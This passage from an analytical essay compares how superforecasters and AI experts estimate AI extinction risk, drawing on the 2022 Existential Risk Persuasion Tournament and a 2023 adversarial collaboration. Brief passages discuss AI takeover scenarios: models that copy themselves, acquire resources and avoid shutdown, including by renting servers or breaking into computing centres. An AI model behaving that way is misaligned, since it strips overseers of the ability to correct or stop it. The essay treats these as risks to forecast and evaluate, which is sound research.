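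Karnofsky once thought people should be pessimistic about any project without feedback, meaning the chance to try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. He softened this view after reading about the history of philanthropy, where he found many people who seemed to have shown remarkable foresight mainly through reasoning. He said he had allowed for successes being easier to find than failures, but he gave no count of either. He still thought that feedback was very valuable and that much of the effective altruism community gave it too little weight.

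He also concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise on AI risk, which made the lack of support from computer scientists less worrying to him. But it also means that the people who had thought hardest about the risk lacked the kind of tested record that makes us trust a cardiologist.

People who have studied the arguments closely do have a record on a related question, how fast AI would progress. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a former doubter recalls thinking that a forecast of AGI by 2047 was ludicrously optimistic, and now believes the AI safety community was right about the pace. The writer treats whether the community has made much difference to the risk as a separate question. The same change of mind about progress could raise someone's doom estimate a good deal. If she thinks AGI would bring a 10% chance of doom, and raises her probability that people build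 it this century from 40% to 90%, her doom estimate for the century rises from 4% to 9%. She might also trust the same people a little more when they say that 10% is too low, since good judgement on one hard question is some evidence of good judgement on another. But their successful forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, and she would still have to decide for herself how dangerous that makes it.

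## Are sceptical forecasters selected too, and have they been more accurate?

Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that were settled within two years. As a group they give low probabilities of AI doom, and few have ties to effective altruism, so sceptics can cite them as a check on the community's estimates. But superforecasters are a selected group too, and some of their forecasts about AI can now be compared with what happened.

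### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence of their views is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute has sometimes swapped these two numbers, but the expert groups in its full report add up to 80, with 32 experts on AI, 15 on general long-run risks, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate.

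Participants first made their forecasts alone, then revised them in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and the members debated and revised their answers again. In the last stage, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning before its members gave their final answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which describes the first three stages, treats the results as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophe but warns that they may still be wrong.

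Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for years after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the other participants' forecasts, and they were scored on how close those predictions came. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had tested the method in an experiment. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. The tournament also offered prizes for well-argued written explanations.

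The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined, and readers' comments on it give the figures for nuclear war.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert on the subject | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
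| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. If AI took permanent control of the world but a million people survived, that would not count as extinction, so the 0.38% estimate for AI extinction covers only part of what most people mean by doom. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, more than five times as high.

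The two groups differed most about AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates was nearly the same for AI as for nuclear war. So an explanation that applies only to AI, such as the influence of Yudkowsky's essays, can't easily account for the whole gap. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Some people may find disasters of any kind more plausible, or think civilisation is more fragile.

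Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Many participants blamed the format. They wrote to mostly anonymous teammates in comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A sceptical participant complained that most of the worried people understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with serious critics.

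A biology expert who expected more biological catastrophes than the superforecasters did could not persuade them, partly because the tournament had rules against sharing dangerous information. So the lack of change in forecasts is poor evidence that either side had heard the other's best case and rejected it. The institute later arranged a longer debate about AI alone.

### How the experts came to be there

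The institute looked for experts by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and the institute offered places to those who seemed to have the most expertise. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. These figures could be read as evidence of a biased sample or of knowledge of the subject.

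We can put a limit on how much the link to effective altruism could have affected the median. Of all 80 experts, 42% had attended a meetup. If the same share holds for the 32 who specialised in AI, about 13 of them had attended one. In the most extreme case, all 13 gave estimates above the group's median, and removing them would make the median the tenth-lowest of the original 32 estimates instead of the midpoint between the sixteenth and seventeenth. The 3% median would barely change if the estimates in that part of the ranking were close together, but it could fall a lot if they were far apart.

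Drop-out also filtered the tournament's participants. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The commenter argued that a long forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange commitment for an academic, so the academics who stay may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. One way to test this would be to give everybody a personality questionnaire and recruit a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

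One participant replied that they had kept going because they had made a commitment, wanted more forecasting in the world and liked the money, motives that have little to do with AI. But one person who left early said they had grown tired of repeating the same general doubt about existential risk for question after question, and felt that the questions nudged people towards concern. This person was neither an expert nor a superforecaster and did not know whether the final results included their answers. A tournament can lose sceptics this way, but we can't tell from one case whether this one lost more sceptics than believers.

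### How superforecasters are selected

Some participants doubted that all the superforecasters deserved the name. One believed the organisers had mistakenly counted them as one. The same person said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Others recalled absurd answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. The institute describes its superforecasters as experienced forecasters with a record of accuracy in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead. The complaints come from a few people who each saw a small part of the tournament, and another participant found that the best discussions came in the later stages.

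A more important problem is that superforecasters may be selected for scepticism, which could be true even if they all had excellent records. When a forum reader suggested that only people with a doom estimate above 1% would bother to become AI safety researchers, another replied that good forecasters who came to think the risk was above 1% may already have left general forecasting to work on AI safety.

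Suppose ten equally skilled forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Their median is 1.5%. If the three most worried become safety researchers, the seven who remain have a median of 0.5%, and the three who left have a median of 20%. The safety researchers' median would then be forty times the forecasters', although the two groups are equally skilled and nobody has changed their mind.

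Nobody seems to have counted how many forecasters left general forecasting because they were worried about AI. Worry does not always draw people away, since McCluskey had spent a lot of time on LessWrong and still signed up as a superforecaster. But if sceptics discount agreement among believers because of selection, they should equally discount agreement among people who kept forecasting elections and oil prices.

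The tests that identify superforecasters may also favour people who tend to expect nothing unusual. Suppose ten questions each concern a shock with a 5% chance of happening. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time scores slightly better than one who correctly said 5%. Over hundreds of such questions, the forecaster who said 5% would score better, but a short record can't reliably distinguish good judgement about rare events from a habit of ruling them out.

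The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the tournament questions that have settled so far. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

### Shared numbers on both sides

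The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates for participants to read. Four were 5%, and the other three were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' final median was 3%. A forum reader suspected that they had been reluctant to move far from the listed estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Anchors can lower estimates as well as raise them. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought others had not wanted to go above 10%. In this participant's view, they took 10% as the most extreme respectable opinion because Toby Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had given figures around there. Another participant estimated that about an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and put in their own numbers. The biology expert who could not share dangerous details admitted having little to contribute on the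 AI questions and going along with everyone else.

The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another, a 750,000-fold difference. The second version asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of familiar probabilities, so it is unclear which change mattered more. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a much smaller effect on experts, who already had considered views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. But even a 1,000-fold reduction would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

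Participants who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. These lower estimates deserve extra weight if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the distant future well.

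However, superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their high scores may partly reflect how well they know each other. That familiarity does not explain why experts with high scores also gave lower estimates. Perhaps people assume others think roughly as they do. If so, somebody whose own estimate is close to the median will predict the median well, while somebody whose estimate is 40% will tend to guess too high.

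### Samotsvety's higher estimates

Some skilled forecasters see a substantial risk from AI. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, 13 forecasters from a group called Samotsvety published their own AI forecasts. They put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happens before anyone builds AI advanced enough to do it. Sempere, who criticised very high doom estimates the following year, belonged to the group.

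This is about twelve times the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, and about 66 times their 0.38% for extinction. The outcomes differ, because AI could take over or kill a tenth of humanity without doing the other. But the gap is so large that the two groups would probably still disagree if they were asked the same question.

One forum member wrote that Samotsvety's record looked better than they would expect from the median superforecaster, especially on AI. Another reader compared the two sets of forecasts, and someone replied with reasons to trust each. The tournament had more participants and offered rewards for accuracy. Samotsvety's members had probably thought about AI for longer and may have known more about the technology, though the writer of the reply was only guessing.

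The tournament's larger number of participants may not be much of an advantage. If the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the tournament's 89 superforecasters count as 1.98 independent estimates and Samotsvety's 13 forecasters as 1.86. If the correlation is 0.1, they count as 9.1 and 5.9. Even a modest amount of shared reasoning removes most of the tournament's advantage in size.

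Samotsvety's forecasters were also a self-selected group. They chose to work together, and they published their estimates on the EA Forum. The same doubt applies to Metaculus, a forecasting website that Alexander suggested was especially popular with rationalists who worry about existential risk. Its users put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% in the summer of 2022 and 15% a year later. The tournament's superforecasters changed their estimates much less. When the institute contacted a few of the tournament's participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their earlier forecasts.

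Another reader noticed that several forecasters Alexander had singled out for strong results, including Samotsvety and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that they might have noticed the pattern because they were worried themselves. People can find a skilled forecaster with almost any estimate from well under 1% to 25%, so their choice of whom to trust can also reflect their own opinion.

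Alexander acknowledged doing this himself. He had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it to 20–25% after reading the tournament's results. This is equivalent to averaging his original estimate with the experts' 3%, with theirs weighted at 27–43%. He said he would have lowered his estimate further if McCluskey had not described the sceptics' arguments, which Alexander found weak.

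### How the forecasts about AI turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI systems in mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
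|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The four outcomes are closely related, since one surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected, could have produced them all. In that case they count as roughly one observation, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. The table is therefore evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but it is much weaker than four independent successes would be. We could then multiply the ratios in the last column, and they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

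Costs show a similar pattern. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters put spending on the most expensive AI training run at $35 million, while experts of all kinds put it at $60 million, the same as an estimate by the research organisation Epoch. But superforecasters expected spending to grow by only 6.4–11% a year and experts by 5.7–19.5%, both far below Epoch's 34–91.4%. Spending takes more than six and a half years to double at 11% a year, compared with less than two and a half at 34%.

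Timing can make an early comparison like this unfair to sceptics. A medal in 2025 disproves a forecast that AI will not win a mathematics medal until 2035, but nobody can disprove a forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2030 until that year arrives. The first forecasts to fail will therefore tend to be those that expected too little progress. This matters for the Olympiad question, but less for questions about a test score on a particular date, where a forecast could just as easily have been too high.

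On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only about AI. Superforecasters' general suspicion of experts' optimism about their own technology seems reasonable, but it misled them about AI.

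The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of many participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answers, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended past trends. Neither side can therefore claim to be better at forecasting in general.

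### What newer panels add

LEAP, the institute's current panel of AI experts, is larger than the tournament was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. In that first report, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity and assist with 18% of US working hours.

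In 2026 the institute said that recent results on AI tests suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. So a group can be more accurate about AI than the superforecasters were in 2022 and still be too cautious. In a survey that April and May, the panel's experts gave a median probability of 80% that AGI would arrive before 2100, under a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform the best professionals in almost every non-physical occupation. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, so superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on that question.

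The panel's risk estimates use the same threshold for catastrophe as the tournament's. The panel's median estimate was a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow, close to the 2.13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave in 2022 without any condition. The superforecasters may have given such a low figure partly because they expected slow progress, though the panel's forecasts came from different people four years later.

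If experts are underestimating progress, they should give more weight to the rapid scenario, for which the panel's median estimate of an AI catastrophe was 10%. Someone who accepts both medians and raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 50% should raise her overall estimate of catastrophe by only half, from 4% to 6%.

### From AI progress to catastrophe

The tournament's participants answered questions that help separate beliefs about progress from beliefs about danger. In a later survey, the institute asked them to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The first row of the table gives the same people's estimates without that assumption.

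| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The gap narrows only a little when both groups assume that AGI arrives, so most of the disagreement about this century must concern what happens after that. The gap narrows a great deal when the deadline moves to 2200, which suggests that many superforecasters thought the danger would take longer to develop. The comparison is rough because only 23 experts answered the survey, which, unlike the tournament, did not define extinction.

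McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. The forecasts that can be checked so far bear on that half. An AI system's winning a mathematics medal does not show whether its successors will try to seize power, whether people will notice in time or whether governments could stop them.

Many participants also argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. About two million people live in the Sahara, and isolated peoples such as those in Papua New Guinea pose no threat that would give an AI a reason to hunt them down. Someone whose forecasts of language model progress were ten years too slow could still be right about this. But the argument is specifically against extinction, and does little to show that permanent disempowerment is unlikely.

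One forum reader argued that expertise matters more when forecasting AI than geopolitics, where history provides clearer comparisons that non-experts can also use. Another called these good points but replied that superforecasters might know more than AI experts about how a struggle between humanity and a hostile AI would go, since that is partly geopolitical. The superforecasters' past record therefore supports them most on the parts of the question that resemble ordinary politics, such as whether governments would cooperate in an emergency.

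The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-range questions and found no clear difference in their views of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero. If short-range skill carried over to existential risk, the most accurate participants should have leaned one way. The result is not decisive, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of each person's skill, and many had nothing to do with AI. Still, neither side can simply cite the better forecasters as support.

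Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments depend on feedback, which is slow for existential risk, and that good short-term indicators of long-term outcomes are hard to find. Even survival until 2100 would raise the odds in favour of the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03.

The next large group of tournament questions settles in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine; if not, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, since both groups thought it unlikely. Even a clear success for the experts would leave open how dangerous AGI is. If AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance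 of extinction this century at about 1%, a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same condition.

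## What happened when concerned and sceptical forecasters heard each other out?

The 2022 tournament did not establish whether its sceptics had ever heard a good case for alarm. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to understand why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

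### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute recruited nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament as sceptics. Each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The institute also sought eleven concerned people who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists at places such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the concerned participants had strong forecasting records.

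The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before it started, the institute asked the sceptics to read Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays about how AI could transform the world, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussions on the project's online forum became combative.

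The sceptics therefore had a thorough introduction to the case for alarm, but it came largely from people connected to Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky helped to found. This was a sensible way to test whether believers' favourite arguments would persuade sceptics, but a poorer way to test whether a case for alarm from people outside effective altruism would do better.

### How far the estimates moved

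Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
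| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group showed no clear movement.

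Little of the fall in the concerned group's estimates looks like the result of persuasion. Three of the six said that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The sixth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. A takeover that leaves most people alive falls outside the project's definition of existential catastrophe, so this person may have been as worried as before. The project also had no comparison group of concerned people who gave estimates in April and May but took no part in the discussions, so some or all of the fall might have happened without the discussions.

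### Had the sceptics simply not heard the arguments?

If unfamiliarity explained the sceptics' low estimates, 80 hours of reading and discussion should have raised them substantially, but this did not happen for these eleven people.

The two groups also seem to have understood most of what they heard. In a final survey, participants listed the best three arguments on each side, and the groups' lists largely matched. The concerned group knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard and considered the case for alarm mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned group cited rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

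However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned view left out a central claim. The concerned group had written that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. Someone can list another person's arguments correctly and still miss the assumption that makes them seem frightening. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

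Other readers disagreed about what the sceptics' lack of movement shows. A superforecaster who had taken part in the tournament but not this project thought it was a bad sign for a complicated argument if careful people spent many hours on it and remained unconvinced. A participant replied that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because they were sceptical. One of the two experts in the sceptical group thought the result was still informative, because the sceptics could have found holes in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points.

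Selection considerably weakens the evidence from forecasters who remain unmoved by the case. Suppose a sound case would raise the estimates of 60% of randomly chosen superforecasters, and an unsound case would raise those of 20%. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the case is sound should drop to 33% after meeting one unmoved superforecaster. Among people who have already heard the case once and rejected it, the figures might be 15% and 5%. Meeting one unmoved member of that group should lower the reader's confidence only to 47%.

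The superforecaster answered that the tournament had supplied the missing evidence. A fairly typical group of superforecasters had not changed their estimates there, under poor conditions, and a more sceptical group had not changed theirs under good conditions, so a typical group would probably not change theirs under good conditions either. This is a reasonable guess, but the sceptics' starting median of 0.10% was about a quarter of the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%, and the people the institute left out may have been the easiest to persuade. Testing the guess would require giving randomly chosen superforecasters the same 80 hours.

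### What might bring them closer

The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. They collected about 250 ideas, mostly on events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour on each of four.

Rosenberg and colleagues imagine an almost perfect crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think it would be 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030, and very low if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will nearly agree, whether or not the boom happens.

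The participants found nothing close to this. Their best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

The answer would help little, as we can see from the pair of participants for whom it had a middling effect. The researchers call them Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

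| | Chance of this result, according to Blake | Chance of this result, according to Yael | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | – | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| METR does not find them | 85% | 68.5% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blending the two people's views gives the finding a 22% chance. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, which is only about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%.

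Even this small improvement depends on Blake being partly right about METR. On Yael's own probabilities, the expected estimate is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, which is where Yael started. A consistent forecaster cannot expect news to move her estimate in a particular direction, because she would already have moved it. The expected gap narrows because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does, and its absence would lower Yael's estimate.

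The same arithmetic makes sceptics look more stubborn than they are. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise her estimate to 1%. Yet the median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the abilities, so sceptics who dismissed theoretical arguments were still willing to respond to a demonstration.

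Participants might still disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that an AI could "avoid" being shut down by renting servers from several companies and restarting its copies, or by breaking into secure private computing centres, which would be far harder.

An economic boom was the perfect crux in the invented example but a poor one in practice. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

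The concerned group split six to five on this question, with the majority finding the growth reassuring, so its members were not all repeating the same line of reasoning. On nine other questions they agreed unanimously about which way an event would move them, while the sceptics were more divided. The concerned group's agreement could reflect shared knowledge of the subject or a shared education in it.

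Answers to hypothetical questions like these can also be unstable. One question described two disasters by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if these disasters happened. When the institute asked again and allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disasters.

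### The next century and the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the population because of AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table compares the groups as the question becomes broader.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned figure divided by sceptics' | Gap |
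|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 points |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 points |
| Any outcome on the longer list by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any outcome on the longer list within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, cites the last row as evidence that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. The two groups nearly agree in that row because it includes milder outcomes and has a longer deadline. Adding the milder outcomes, with the deadline unchanged, accounts for most of the fall in the ratio between the groups' estimates, but it widens the gap in percentage points.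 Only the longer deadline narrows that gap.

The groups mainly disagree about when the danger will come. If humanity gets through this century without any of the listed outcomes, the sceptics' medians imply a roughly 24% chance of one in the following nine centuries, compared with roughly 8% for the concerned group. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but they suggest that the sceptics would then be the more worried group.

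Both concerned and sceptical participants thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so an expected stall in AI progress doesn't explain their disagreement. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They gave a 20% chance of society deciding this by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

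Several sceptics also objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high", and that policymakers should therefore respond to them in the same way.

### Which claim needs the extraordinary evidence?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would keep living safely alongside something more intelligent, given that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

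A concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, said that people's starting points lead sceptics to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and concerned people to list what must go right for it to survive. If extinction needs three independent failures, each with a 10% chance, the risk is 0.1%. If survival needs three independent successes, each with a 93% chance, the risk is about 20%. These invented inputs roughly reproduce the groups' medians, so Harms's complaint about dividing an event into stages applies to both groups.

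One EA Forum reader thought the concerned group had to rely on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history. The superforecaster agreed that this was probably why, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Another reader suggested checking whether concerned people also trust such arguments on subjects other than AI. If so, researchers can test this general way of reasoning on questions with known answers. If not, concerned people may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold.

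### Different starting points or loyalty to peers?

When the researchers ranked the questions about events by 2030, the most informative for each group was about the views of people like themselves. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) would say by then that their estimate had halved.

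| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance that it happens | Estimate of catastrophe if it does | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become worried | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters become worried | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |

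If the groups differed only in their starting probabilities of catastrophe, each piece of news should multiply both groups' odds by about the same amount. The last two rows contradict this. For the median concerned participant, the odds of catastrophe are about 7.5 times lower if the alignment researchers change their minds than if they don't. For the median sceptic, the odds are the same either way. So the groups also disagree about what counts as evidence and whose judgement is worth following.

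Social ties would produce the same pattern. People may follow their friends and colleagues because disagreeing is uncomfortable, or because they reason that if people whose judgement they trust have changed their minds, those people have probably learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reason is more likely. One sceptic said that the alignment researchers thought too differently for their change of mind to matter much by itself, and that it would depend on their reasons. That fits the second reason, but people can defer to their peers without noticing, so their own explanations can't show which reason is correct.

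The superforecaster on the EA Forum suspected that loyalty would affect the concerned group more. People who work on AI safety feel very important because they believe they may save the world, while a superforecaster gives up little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. On this view, the concerned participants should have changed their estimates less than the sceptics did, but they changed them more. This is a weak test of loyalty, though, because the three who attributed their change to the response to GPT-4 could lower their estimates without conceding that their earlier ones had been wrong.

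Temperament may also help explain the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests they may be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. If temperament affects how people respond to long theoretical arguments, two communities with opposite views could form without anyone deferring to others. But the institute had recruited the sceptics from people who took part in a long forecasting tournament and explained their answers well, so their diligence may be weak evidence about sceptics in general.

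### Evidence from other debates

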